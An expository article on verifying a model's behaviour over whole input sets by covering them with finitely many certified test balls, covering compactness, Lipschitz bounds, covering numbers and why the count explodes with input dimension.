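# Covering an input space with finitely many test balls: compactness, covering numbers and infinite dimensions

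## Test balls, covers and compact sets

Covering an input space with test balls turns a finite number of tests into a guarantee about infinitely many inputs. The model being tested can be any system that takes an input and returns an output, such as an image classifier or a controller that steers a vehicle. A tester runs it on some inputs and checks the results. If the model's behaviour cannot change too fast from one input to the next, each passed test also guarantees that the model would pass on every input in a ball around the tested one. If finitely many of these balls cover the input space, a finite list of tests guarantees that the model passes on every input. Whether such a list exists depends largely on the shape of the input space. The vocabulary for discussing this comes from analysis and topology, where Maurice Fréchet introduced the word "compact" in the first years of the twentieth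 century.

Without some limit on how fast the behaviour changes, a passed test implies very little about nearby inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with built-in limits of this kind, point out that testing a set of known cases gives no guarantee about perturbations outside that set. In a great many trained networks, some changes to an input that are too small to see or hear flip the output. Finding these "adversarial examples" deliberately takes fairly little computation, but small random disturbances rarely produce one, so a tester can work through a long list of cases without encountering any.

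### From one test to a ball

The *input set*, X, is the set of inputs over which the tester wants a guarantee. A *metric* d(x, y) measures how far apart two inputs are, and the choice of metric affects which changes count as small. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), each with a brightness between 0 and 1, one option is to define distance as the largest change in any single pixel. Raising one pixel by 0.3 then moves the image a distance of 0.3, while raising every pixel by 0.01 moves it only 0.01. Under the ordinary Euclidean distance, the same two changes have distances of 0.3 and 0.28. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, use metrics of this family because most of the related literature does, and they call the choice of an adequate metric an open problem. A guarantee about small pixel changes need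 not apply to an image that has been shifted sideways, even if the two images look alike.

The *score*, g(x), is a real number that is positive exactly when the model behaves acceptably on input x. For a vehicle controller it might be the clearance the vehicle keeps from an obstacle, minus the clearance the rules require. The *margin* is the value of the score at an input that passes. A *Lipschitz constant* is a number L such that the score changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs:

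|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every x and y in X.

If a test passes with margin m, an input at distance r from the test input has a score of at least m − Lr, which is positive when r is less than m/L. The distance m/L is the *certified radius*, and the inputs closer than that to the test input make up the *test ball*.

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the metric is ordinary distance, and L = 2. A tester tries three inputs:

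| Tested input | Score | Certified radius | Test ball within [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | from 0 up to, but not including, 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.30 | from just above 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |

The balls around the tests at 0.2 and 0.8 cover 95 per cent of the interval. The model could still fail in the strip from 0.45 to 0.5, which lies outside both balls, because a score of −0.05 at 0.475 is consistent with both results and with L = 2. The ball around the test at 0.5 covers this strip, so the three tests settle the result for every number in the interval.

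The size of the balls depends on L. With L = 4, the same three results would have given balls half as wide, covering only 65 per cent of the interval. Too large a value of L therefore requires more tests, while too small a value makes the balls larger than the results justify. Zhou and colleagues ask for a tight upper bound for this reason. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues note that ordinary training leaves its value unknown, and that the quick estimate, which multiplies the constants of the layers, is typically far too large. A large margin at an input is not enough on its own either, since the network can lose it within a tiny distance.

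### Stable outputs, correct outputs, and whole input sets

The margin we can compute from a classifier's output alone is the winning class's score minus the runner-up's. In the Euclidean case, the radius is this margin divided by √2 · L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of class scores, because the difference between two scores can change faster than the vector does. The predicted label is guaranteed to stay the same within this radius, but it may be wrong. Brau and colleagues observe that if the model is confidently wrong at the centre, the certificate guarantees that it remains confidently wrong throughout the ball. To certify correctness, the model would need access to the true answer when it makes the prediction, and they think no current approach comes close.

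A person can check the label at the centre. The conclusion that this label is right throughout the ball then depends on the belief that a slightly altered image of a 3 is still a 3, which no property of the network can establish. By contrast, the controller's score measures clearance directly, so a positive score at an untested input means acceptable behaviour there, provided the rules require the right clearance.

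Robustness claims also differ in how much of the input set they apply to. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual definitions. *Local robustness* fixes one reference input and a radius ε, and requires every input within ε of it to receive the same label. *Global robustness* takes a box of inputs and two tolerances, ε and δ, and requires a chosen output of the network to differ by at most δ between any two inputs in the box that are within ε of each other. The paper's example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic should produce similar control actions throughout the box.

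Other writers use "global" to mean local robustness around every input at once. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses it this way to describe what a network designer would ideally like to know. No useful classifier can have that property over the set of all possible images. A picture of a 3 can be changed into a picture of an 8 in steps shorter than ε, and if no step may change the label, both pictures get the same label. A claim about a whole input set therefore has to leave out the images near a boundary between labels, allow a tolerance such as δ, or concern a score that can stay positive everywhere. The last of these, g(x) > 0 for every x in X, is the form that suits covers.

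Verifiers that handle a whole input set do not scale to the networks that local verifiers can manage, so it is common to verify only balls around the images in a test set and treat the result as an estimate for the rest. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen find this helpful for comparing networks but state that it carries no guarantee for unseen balls. One of their measurements shows that such balls are far from being a cover. In the test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the two closest images differ by 0.33 in their most different pixel, and most images are considerably farther from their nearest neighbour. The radii in use are typically much smaller than 0.33, and if all the balls have the same radius, no two of them touch when it is below 0.165, half that distance.

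### Covers and compact sets

A *cover* of X is a collection of sets that together contain every point of X. Here, a *finite cover* means a cover made of finitely many balls. The three test balls in the table are a finite cover of the interval from 0 to 1.

A set is *compact* if every cover of it by open sets contains a finite cover. A set is open if it includes a little room around each of its points, as a test ball does because it excludes its boundary. Every bounded set has some finite cover, since a single large enough ball covers it, but compactness requires that finitely many sets from any open cover be enough, however small those sets are. Testers need this stronger property because the margins determine the sizes of their balls, and the margins may be small in places.

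In *Compactness and Compactification*, Terence Tao describes compact spaces as "almost finite". On a finite set, any function with a finite value at each point is bounded. This can fail on an infinite set, but on a compact set it holds for continuous functions. Tao calls the step from control near each point to control everywhere a local-to-global principle. A tester wants to take the same kind of step, from individual balls to a whole input set.

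Three sets of numbers show what can go wrong.

The real line is too long for finitely many intervals of a fixed length to cover. Scientific American's *What Does Compactness Really Mean?* illustrates this with intervals of length one. Intervals placed at every integer and half-integer cover the line, but any hundred of them cover at most a hundred units of it.

The open interval (0, 1), which leaves out its endpoints, is bounded but not compact. The same article covers it with the intervals (1/2, 1), (1/3, 1), (1/4, 1) and so on. Any finite selection of these has a largest member, and the numbers between 0 and that member's left end are not covered. A similar problem can arise in testing. Suppose the score is g(x) = x and the tester uses L = 2, which is safe but larger than necessary. Every input in (0, 1) passes. A test at x has margin x, so its ball runs from x/2 to 3x/2. After any finite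 number of tests, the inputs below a/2 are still uncovered, where a is the smallest input tested, so the tester never finishes.

The closed interval [0, 1] includes its endpoints and is compact. The intervals in the article's example no longer cover it, since none contains 0 or 1. In the tester's example, the set now includes the input 0, whose score is 0 and therefore not positive. A single test there finds the failure that made the nearby margins so small. Adding points to a set can make it easier to handle, which is a little odd, and Scientific American calls compactness a "peculiar" kind of smallness.

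A metric space is compact exactly when it is complete and totally bounded. A set is *totally bounded* if, for every radius above zero, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. A set is *complete* if every sequence whose terms become arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. The interval (0, 1) is not complete, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which is outside the interval.

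| Set | Totally bounded | Complete | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | yes | no | no |
| the real line | no | yes | no |
| [0, 1] | yes | yes | yes |

The Heine–Borel theorem gives a quicker check in Euclidean space, where a set is compact exactly when it is bounded and contains its boundary.

An *ε-net* is a set of points in X such that every input lies within ε of one of them. If the result of each test holds for every input within ε, testing the points of an ε-net is enough to cover X. The *covering number* N(X, ε) is the smallest number of closed balls of radius ε, centred in X, that cover X. For [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form an ε-net and no four points do, so N = 5. A tester with L = 2 could use these five points if every margin were above 0.2. At ε = 0.01, N = 50. The *metric entropy* is the logarithm of the covering number. In base 2, it is roughly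 the number of bits needed to locate a point of X to within about ε.

Some bounded sets can be covered by finitely many large balls but not by finitely many small ones. The *measure of non-compactness* of a set is the smallest radius above which finitely many balls suffice to cover it. It is zero for every compact set, such as [0, 1]. It is also zero for (0, 1), which is not compact because it lacks its endpoints, so a value of zero guarantees total boundedness but not completeness.

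### Inputs with finitely and infinitely many dimensions

A space is finite-dimensional if a fixed, finite number of coordinates describes every point in it. Images with a fixed number of pixels are the standard example. An MNIST digit has 784 coordinates, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072. Zhou and colleagues remark that a network's input space is in practice a bounded region such as [−M, M]ⁿ, where each of the n coordinates lies between −M and M, and that this region is compact. Switching between the maximum-pixel metric and the Euclidean metric in a finite-dimensional space changes radii and covering numbers but not which sets are compact. The corresponding switch in infinitely many dimensions can also change which sets are compact.

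In an *infinite-dimensional space*, a finite list of coordinates is not enough to describe every point. For example, a continuous-time sound signal is a function that gives the air pressure at every instant. One second of a recording at 16,000 samples per second is a point in a 16,000-dimensional space, but the signal can vary between samples, however closely they are spaced. The definitions of scores, margins and test balls still apply, because we can measure the distance between two functions, for instance as the largest gap between their curves. But a bounded set of functions that contains its boundary may not be compact, unlike in finite dimensions.

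Some models take functions as inputs. Familiar architectures map one finite-dimensional space to another, and *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) describes how to rework them into *neural operators*, which map functions to functions. Neural operators are mainly used to solve differential equations. *PIKFNO* (2026) lists coefficient fields, source terms and boundary conditions among the possible inputs, with the solution of the equation as the output. A coefficient field gives a property of the material at every point. For example, *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) includes the equation for Darcy flow, the slow seepage of a fluid through porous ground, where the permeability field gives how easily the fluid passes through each location.

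A computer receives only finitely many numbers, and *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) states that the model therefore works from the continuous function's values at a finite set of points. On a 100 by 100 grid, a permeability field is a list of 10,000 numbers, and a tester may treat it like an image, but the guarantee then applies only to that grid. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million coordinates, which makes it a new input set with a new covering problem. A neural operator has to accept both grids, because its purpose is to give consistent answers at any resolution. A guarantee about the ground itself has to range over functions rather than only grid values, or else include a bound on the error the grid introduces. For neural operators that error vanishes as the grid gets finer, but *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*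 lists measuring and controlling it in practical cases among the field's open problems.

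## What theorems guarantee when the input set is compact

The set of all images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, inclusive, is bounded and contains its boundary, so it is compact by the Heine–Borel theorem. Émile Borel proved a first version of the theorem in 1895, for covers whose members can be listed one after another. In the same year, Pierre Cousin proved a version very close to the tester's problem. He showed that if every point of a closed, bounded region of the plane has a circle around it, then finitely many of those circles cover the region.

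The usual proof repeatedly cuts a box into smaller boxes. Suppose some collection of open balls covers the box but no finite selection from it does. Halving every side produces smaller boxes, and at least one of them also has no finite cover from the collection, since otherwise the finite selections for the pieces would combine into one for the whole. Repeating this with that smaller box gives a sequence of boxes that shrinks to a single point p, which lies in the original box because the box contains its boundary. Some ball in the collection contains p and a small region around it, so it contains every sufficiently small box in the sequence. This is a contradiction, because no finite selection of balls was supposed to cover any of those boxes. Any other closed, bounded set has the same property because it is a closed subset of a box.

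Suppose every input in a compact set X passes, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the score g. Each input x then has a test ball of positive radius g(x)/L. These balls cover X because each contains its own centre, and since X is compact, finitely many of them also cover it. Testing the centres of those balls would therefore prove that the model behaves acceptably on all of X.

This guarantee has limited practical use because its proof assumes that every input passes, which is what the tester wanted to find out. The proof is also by contradiction, so it doesn't give the centres of the balls or how many balls are needed. A finite cover may require twenty-five tests for one model and more than anyone could ever run for another.

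### A certificate that a tester can use

A tester can avoid the circularity by choosing the centres first. Take an r-net of X, with points c₁, …, c_N, and run the model on each. If

g(cᵢ) > L · r for every i,

then g is positive on the whole of X. To see why, pick any input x and a centre cᵢ within r of it. The score can fall by at most L · r between the two, so

g(x) ≥ g(cᵢ) − L · d(x, cᵢ) > L · r − L · r = 0.

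Nothing here assumes that the model passes on untested inputs. The argument needs only a finite net, so a totally bounded set would do.

Compactness matters for the converse. Suppose g is at least m everywhere on X, for some m > 0. Any net with r < m/L then succeeds, because the score at every centre is at least m, which is more than L · r. Such an m always exists when X is compact, because a continuous score that is positive everywhere on a compact set has a positive minimum. On the open interval (0, 1), the score g(x) = x from the earlier example has no positive lower bound, and every finite net fails.

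Together, the two directions suggest testing a net and, if the result is inconclusive, halving r and testing a finer one. If the smallest score on X, m, is positive, this procedure stops with a guarantee, at the latest when r drops below m/L. If some input has a score of −a, the procedure finds a failure once r is below a/L, since the nearest centre must then also score below zero. The procedure can run forever only if the smallest score is exactly zero. The tester does not know m in advance, so cannot predict how long the procedure will take. However, an inconclusive round still shows that the smallest score on X lies between s − L · r and s, where s is the lowest score in the net.

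Statisticians use the same inequality to reconstruct a whole function from samples. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) treats functions with L = 1 on a compact metric space. If the samples hit every member of a sufficiently fine cover, they form an ε-net, and the estimate at x is the largest value of f(xₙ) − d(xₙ, x) over the samples xₙ. For a general L, a tester would use

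g₋(x) = the largest of g(cᵢ) − L · d(x, cᵢ) over all centres.

The function g₋ never exceeds g, and if the test points form an r-net, it is at most 2 · L · r below g. It is positive exactly on the test balls, so the balls cover X if and only if g₋ is positive on all of X.

Suppose, for example, that the input set is the unit square, so each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and that the distance between two inputs is the larger of their two coordinate differences. A ball of radius r is then a square of side 2r. If L = 4 and the model's smallest score is 0.5, r has to be below 0.5/4 = 0.125. With r = 0.1, the 25 points whose coordinates are each 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 form a net. The model's score at each of these points has to be above L · r = 0.4, and it is, because the score is never below 0.5.

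Sixteen tests would not quite be enough. Squares of radius 0.125 fit four to a side, but the threshold becomes 4 × 0.125 = 0.5, and a centre that scores exactly 0.5 does not exceed it. Any cover by equal squares with a radius below 0.125 needs at least 25 of them, because the 25 points with coordinates 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are at least 0.25 apart and no such square contains two of them. A tester could use fewer tests only where the score is well above 0.5, which allows larger squares.

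### Why continuity alone is not enough

The certificate depends on the number L, and compactness does not supply it. Suppose a tester tries 1,001 evenly spaced inputs in [0, 1], from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and the model scores 1 on every one. The score could still be

g(x) = −1 + 4,000 · |x − 0.5005| within 0.0005 of 0.5005, and 1 everywhere else.

This function is continuous. It equals 1 at the tested points 0.500 and 0.501 and falls to −1 halfway between them. A million tests would not rule out such a dip, because any finite list of tests leaves gaps that a narrower dip could fit into. If the tester knows that L = 4, the dip is impossible, because the score between two neighbouring tests cannot fall below 1 − 4 × 0.0005 = 0.998.

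By a well-known theorem, every continuous function on a compact set is *uniformly continuous*, which means that for every tolerance η there is a distance δ such that any two inputs closer than δ have scores within η of each other. But δ depends on the function, and no single δ works for all continuous functions. For the function with the dip, a δ of 0.00025 works when η = 1. If the dip were ten times narrower, δ would have to be ten times smaller. The tester would see the same passing scores with either function, so δ has to come from something other than the tests.

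Any known limit on the rate of change will do, not only a Lipschitz constant, but a weaker limit makes the balls smaller. Brau and colleagues recount that Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote his inequality in 1864 in a more general form, |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ M · |x − y|^α, which mathematicians now call a Hölder condition. Under this condition, a passed test with margin m clears a radius of (m/M)^(1/α). With M = 4, α = 1/2 and m = 0.5, the radius is about 0.016, compared with 0.125 for a Lipschitz constant of 4.

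Trained networks can lose large margins over short distances. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard collection) for two classifiers. In an ordinary network, ResNet-56, the margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network with a built-in limit on its rate of change has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

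### What happens at a decision boundary

The chain of small steps from a 3 to an 8 already rules out a constant label within a fixed distance of every image. Shrinking the balls near the boundary, where two labels tie and the margin is zero, does not help. Suppose a straight line in a box of images runs from one labelled 3 to one labelled 8, and let p be the point where the initial unbroken run of 3s ends. Every ball around p, however small, contains an image labelled 3 and an image with some other label, so no collection of constant-label balls, finite or infinite, covers p. Zhou and colleagues give the general result that a classifier on a box is continuous only if it assigns the same label everywhere. Continuity would make the set of inputs with each label open, and a box is connected, so it cannot be split into two or more non-empty, non-overlapping open sets.

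Removing an open band around the boundary leaves a closed and bounded set, on which the margin has a positive minimum. Removing only the boundary is not enough, because the remaining set is not closed. The margins and the balls shrink towards zero near the missing boundary, as they did near the missing endpoint of (0, 1). Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by letting a classifier return a set of labels. Any version that is robust in their sense must return more than one label somewhere. The tightest version returns more than one label only on the boundary, which usually has zero volume, but it is not known in general whether a computer can calculate this version. In practice, people settle for a version that returns more than one label on a wider band.

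Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the band into the classifier by adding an extra output that means "no answer". Let j be the winning class, yᵢ the score of class i, and Kᵢ a Lipschitz constant for that score. The extra output gets the score

the largest of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε over the other classes i.

If the top score still exceeds this, no other class's score can overtake it within a distance of ε, even if the top score falls and the other rises as fast as their constants allow. Otherwise the network abstains. Two inputs that receive different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

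A network that always abstains satisfies the rule that conflicting answers stay apart, so the useful measure is how often the network answers correctly. On MNIST with ε = 1.58 in Euclidean distance, Leino and colleagues obtained correct, certified answers on 63 per cent of the test images. The rule holds over the whole input space, but each certificate applies only to an individual image.

Another way to define the band is by confidence, the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, require two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network is highly confident about both. They found that networks that seem intuitively secure could fail an earlier definition, which forbade any small change to the input from turning a confident label into a different one, even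 a low-confidence one. Their version avoids the connectedness problem because two labels that tie for first place can each have a probability of at most one half, so any threshold above that excludes the boundary.

Their tool, TwoSafe, checks the property by following a pair of inputs through the network together, keeping an outer estimate of the values each can take and of the difference between them. It uses no test balls. It handled networks with up to 500 ReLU units in one layer and up to 561 input dimensions, whereas the previous tool for such claims had reached 15 units. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The case studies include a classifier of human movement for wearable devices. These networks are small by present standards, but the guarantee covers every pair of inputs in the set.

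A tester can also leave the space between the classes out of the input set. If the set of real 3s and the set of real 8s are both compact and do not overlap, they are some positive distance apart, and a score can stay positive on both. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, notes that standard image collections are separated at radii far larger than researchers usually try to certify. He also proves that if points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, some function classifies all of them correctly and certifies each at radius ε. However, the measurements cover only the images in a collection, and nobody has a description of the set of all real 3s from which to compute a net.

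The obstacle does not arise when the output is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. Zhou and colleagues show that networks with real-valued outputs always have robust extensions that agree with the network at every input, which is impossible for a classifier with two or more labels. The tester then limits how much the output may change instead of requiring it to stay the same. For example, the (ε, δ) property of Fukuda and colleagues holds on the whole box whenever L · ε ≤ δ, where L is measured for the chosen output.

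### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Whichever form the claim takes, a method based on test balls needs an upper bound on L. For a differentiable score on a convex set such as a box, the smallest valid L in Euclidean distance is the largest length of the gradient on the set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the ways of bounding L. The simplest is to multiply the bounds for a network's individual layers. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁ · L₂. The factor is the matrix's largest singular value for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, and 1 for ReLU.

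The product is always a valid upper bound, but it is often far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, yet the two together return the input unchanged and have a constant of 1. The product is too large here because the two layers stretch different directions the most. Overestimates of the individual constants also multiply. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave the sigmoid, a common activation function, a constant of 1 when the exact value is 1/4. With five sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the bound 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger.

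On the unit square with a smallest score of 0.5, a looser bound on L quickly raises the number of equal balls needed to be sure that the certificate succeeds:

| Bound on L | Radius must be below | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 81 |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 1,681 |
| 400 | 0.00125 | 160,801 |

This is for two input dimensions, and the penalty grows steeply with more.

Computing the smallest L exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and Zhou and colleagues add that even approximating it well is hard. Sampling methods instead estimate L by measuring the slope at many inputs and extrapolating to the largest. CLEVER, a widely known method of this kind, scales to large networks, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it gives no formal certificate, and Zhou and colleagues report that its estimate can fall well below the true value. As with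 the narrow dip, the steepest part of the function may lie between the samples. The power method, the standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value, also approaches that value from below, so Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early inflates the certified radius.

Optimisation methods give true upper bounds that are tighter than the product. LipSDP, the best-known of them, treats all the layers together in one large problem, and the computation needed grows very quickly with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits this into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. It also restricts the bound to a ball around a chosen input. Over the whole space, each ReLU unit may have a slope of 0 or 1. In a small enough ball, many units stay on one side of their threshold, so their slope is fixed and the bound tightens.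 When the ball is very small, the bound is close to the exact rate of change at its centre.

Local bounds suit a cover well because certifying a ball requires L to be valid only within that ball. It is enough that g(cᵢ) > Lᵢ · r, where Lᵢ is valid within r of cᵢ. However, the tester must calculate Lᵢ separately for each centre and recalculate it after enlarging r. With a single global constant, each test takes one run of the network.

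The alternative is to build the network so that its constant is small from the start. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for doing this into three families. The first adds a penalty during training that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves all distances, but the matrix may not become exactly orthogonal. The second passes the weights through a formula whose result always has a constant of at most 1. The third uses a training algorithm that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at every step.

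In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this last approach and replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their models have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet photographs, they raised the share of images classified correctly and certified at radius 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz-based models.

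The radii of the balls depend on the margins as well as on L, so a small L alone does not produce large balls. Dividing every output of a network by 100 divides both L and the margins by 100, which leaves the radii unchanged. To enlarge the balls, training has to increase the margins while L stays fixed. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two small image classifiers that are both about 45 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. At equal margins, the first would have balls about 500 times as wide, but its margins are also smaller. Its accuracy held up better than the second's as attacks were allowed to change the input more.

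Some of the loss would remain even if L were exact. Ideally, the score at an input would equal its distance from the decision boundary, so that the test ball reached exactly to the boundary. Leino shows that networks built from ReLU and similar piecewise-linear units cannot achieve this in general, because the points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curve, while the certified region of such a network has straight edges. In his example, d perpendicular faces meet at a corner, and a Lipschitz certificate fails to clear a cube of inputs opposite it. For d = 2, 79 per cent of that cube lies within the required distance of the corner, but for d = 10 only about 0.25 per cent does. Extra units can round off the corner, but they make the network larger.

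Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have no finite L over the whole input space. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the rate of change grows with the size of the input, much as the slope of x² grows with x. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) cites a bound that holds when the inputs lie in a ball of fixed radius, so restricting a transformer to a compact input set at least makes L finite.

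The Lipschitz bound can still be enormous. Newhouse and colleagues modified the attention layers and limited the weights throughout training. With 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, their model predicted 21 per cent of the tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits until the accuracies matched, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, at which a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 10⁻²⁶³. The largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The network evidently stays far below its theoretical worst case, but a tester cannot use a maximum observed on one batch as a bound.

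## How many test balls are needed as the dimension grows

Each added input multiplies the number of tests needed, even when the tester knows the smallest valid L. The 25 tests that covered the unit square used five values along each side. With three inputs, the same spacing takes 5³ = 125 tests, and with ten it takes 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

### Counting balls by volume

Let B be the unit ball in d dimensions, the set of points within distance 1 of a centre. For any ε up to 1, its covering number satisfies

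(1/ε)^d ≤ N(B, ε) ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d.

The bounds hold for every norm, including the Euclidean and the maximum-pixel distance.

The lower bound comes from comparing volumes. In d dimensions, multiplying a ball's radius by ε multiplies its volume by ε^d, so N balls of radius ε fill at most N · ε^d times the volume of B. If they cover B, then N · ε^d is at least 1, so N must be at least (1/ε)^d.

The upper bound uses a *packing*, a set of points that are all more than ε apart. Start with one point in B and keep adding points of B for as long as another one fits. Balls of radius ε/2 around these points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. If there are M points, then

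M · (ε/2)^d ≤ (1 + ε/2)^d, so M ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d.

The process must therefore stop. When it does, every point of B lies within ε of a chosen point, since any point farther away could still be added. The packing is therefore an ε-net, and the balls of radius ε around its M points cover B.

For ε = 0.1, the lower and upper bounds are 100 and 441 in two dimensions, and 10¹⁰ and about 1.7 × 10¹³ in ten. The gap is wide, but both bounds grow exponentially with the dimension d.

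For a cube, we can count exactly. In the maximum-coordinate distance, a ball of radius r is itself a cube with sides of length 2r. Let n be 1/(2r) rounded up to a whole number. Then

N([0,1]^d, r) = n^d.

Cutting each side into n equal parts gives pieces no longer than 2r, so n^d balls are enough. Fewer are not enough, for the same reason as on the unit square. If n is at least 2, the n^d points whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/(n − 1) are more than 2r apart, because n − 1 is less than 1/(2r). No ball can contain two of these points, so covering them takes at least n^d balls.

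### The count for images

| Input set | Radius | Values per coordinate | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 grey images (784 values) | 0.1 | 5 | 5⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| the same | 0.2 | 3 | 3⁷⁸⁴, about 10³⁷⁴ |
| the same | 0.3 | 2 | 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶ |
| 32 by 32 colour images (3,072 values) | 8/255 | 16 | 16³⁰⁷², about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ tests, enough to cover the space of 38-pixel images at r = 0.1.

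Using Euclidean distance doesn't make the number of test balls manageable. In 784 dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius 1.58, the radius at which Leino and colleagues certified MNIST digits, fills less than 10⁻⁴⁹⁷ of the volume of the cube of images, so covering the cube takes more than 10⁴⁹⁷ such balls.

Using larger balls greatly reduces the number needed, but still leaves far too many to test. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, observe that at any one input, at most half the units in each layer of a small MNIST network were active. A local bound on L that ignores units that stay off nearby is two to three times smaller than the global bound in typical settings. If the radius grew from 0.1 to 0.3 as a result, the number of balls would fall from 10⁵⁴⁸ to 10²³⁶. The problem disappears only at r = 0.5, where a single ball around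 a uniformly mid-grey image contains every image.

The number of balls is just as large when the input space is finite. An 8-bit file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32 by 32 colour images (about 10⁷³⁹⁸). In principle a tester could check all of them and would not need a Lipschitz constant. A ball of radius 8/255 spans 17 levels of each value, and it takes 16 such ranges to cover 256 levels, so covering this finite set also takes 16³⁰⁷² balls. That is only the square root of the number of images, but it is still far too many to test.

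### Why a cleverer choice of tests does not help

For a model with the same margin everywhere, no other way of using the test results would reduce these numbers.

Take the unit square again, with L = 4 and a score of 0.5 at every tested input. Suppose the tester runs 24 of the 25 points and skips the one at the centre of the square. The nearest tested points are 0.2 away from it. The score could then be

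h(x) = the smaller of 0.5 and −0.3 + 4 · d(x, centre).

This function changes by at most 4 times the distance between any two points and equals 0.5 at all 24 tested points. It is −0.3 at the centre, so the model fails there. A tester who knows only L and the results cannot tell h from a model that always scores 0.5.

The same construction works for any tests and any margins. A tester can calculate the lower estimate g₋ from the results. It is positive only on the test balls, has Lipschitz constant L, and agrees with every test result. If the balls leave a gap, g₋ is therefore a possible model that passes all the same tests but fails in the gap. A tester who wants certainty has to close every gap, however the results are analysed. When every test returns the margin m, this takes at least N(X, m/L) tests, which is at least 5⁷⁸⁴ for 28 by 28 images with m/L = 0.1.

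Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't change this. If every result is m, an adaptive rule produces one particular list of inputs, which the tester could have written down beforehand, so the argument applies to that list. Randomly chosen inputs also leave gaps unless there are enough of them to cover X.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study a closely related problem, in which a program must find the maximum of an unknown function to within ε and prove that it has. In one of their examples, from nuclear engineering, a higher output means a greater hazard, and a safety authority may want a guaranteed bound on the worst case. If the function is constant, the first input tried attains the maximum, but proving this takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, because a bump higher than ε could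 lie between widely spaced points.

### Uneven margins

The constant score is the worst case, and many models need fewer tests. Suppose the score on the unit cube is 2.5 at the centre and falls towards the faces at the full rate L = 4, in the maximum-coordinate distance. It reaches 0.5 at the faces, so its smallest value is the same as in the earlier example. But one test at the centre has a certified radius of 2.5/4 = 0.625, which is enough to cover the whole cube in any number of dimensions.

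In general, a ball around x has a volume proportional to (g(x)/L)^d, so the number of balls a region needs is roughly its volume divided by that. Adding up over the input set gives a count of the order of

∫ (L/g(x))^d dx.

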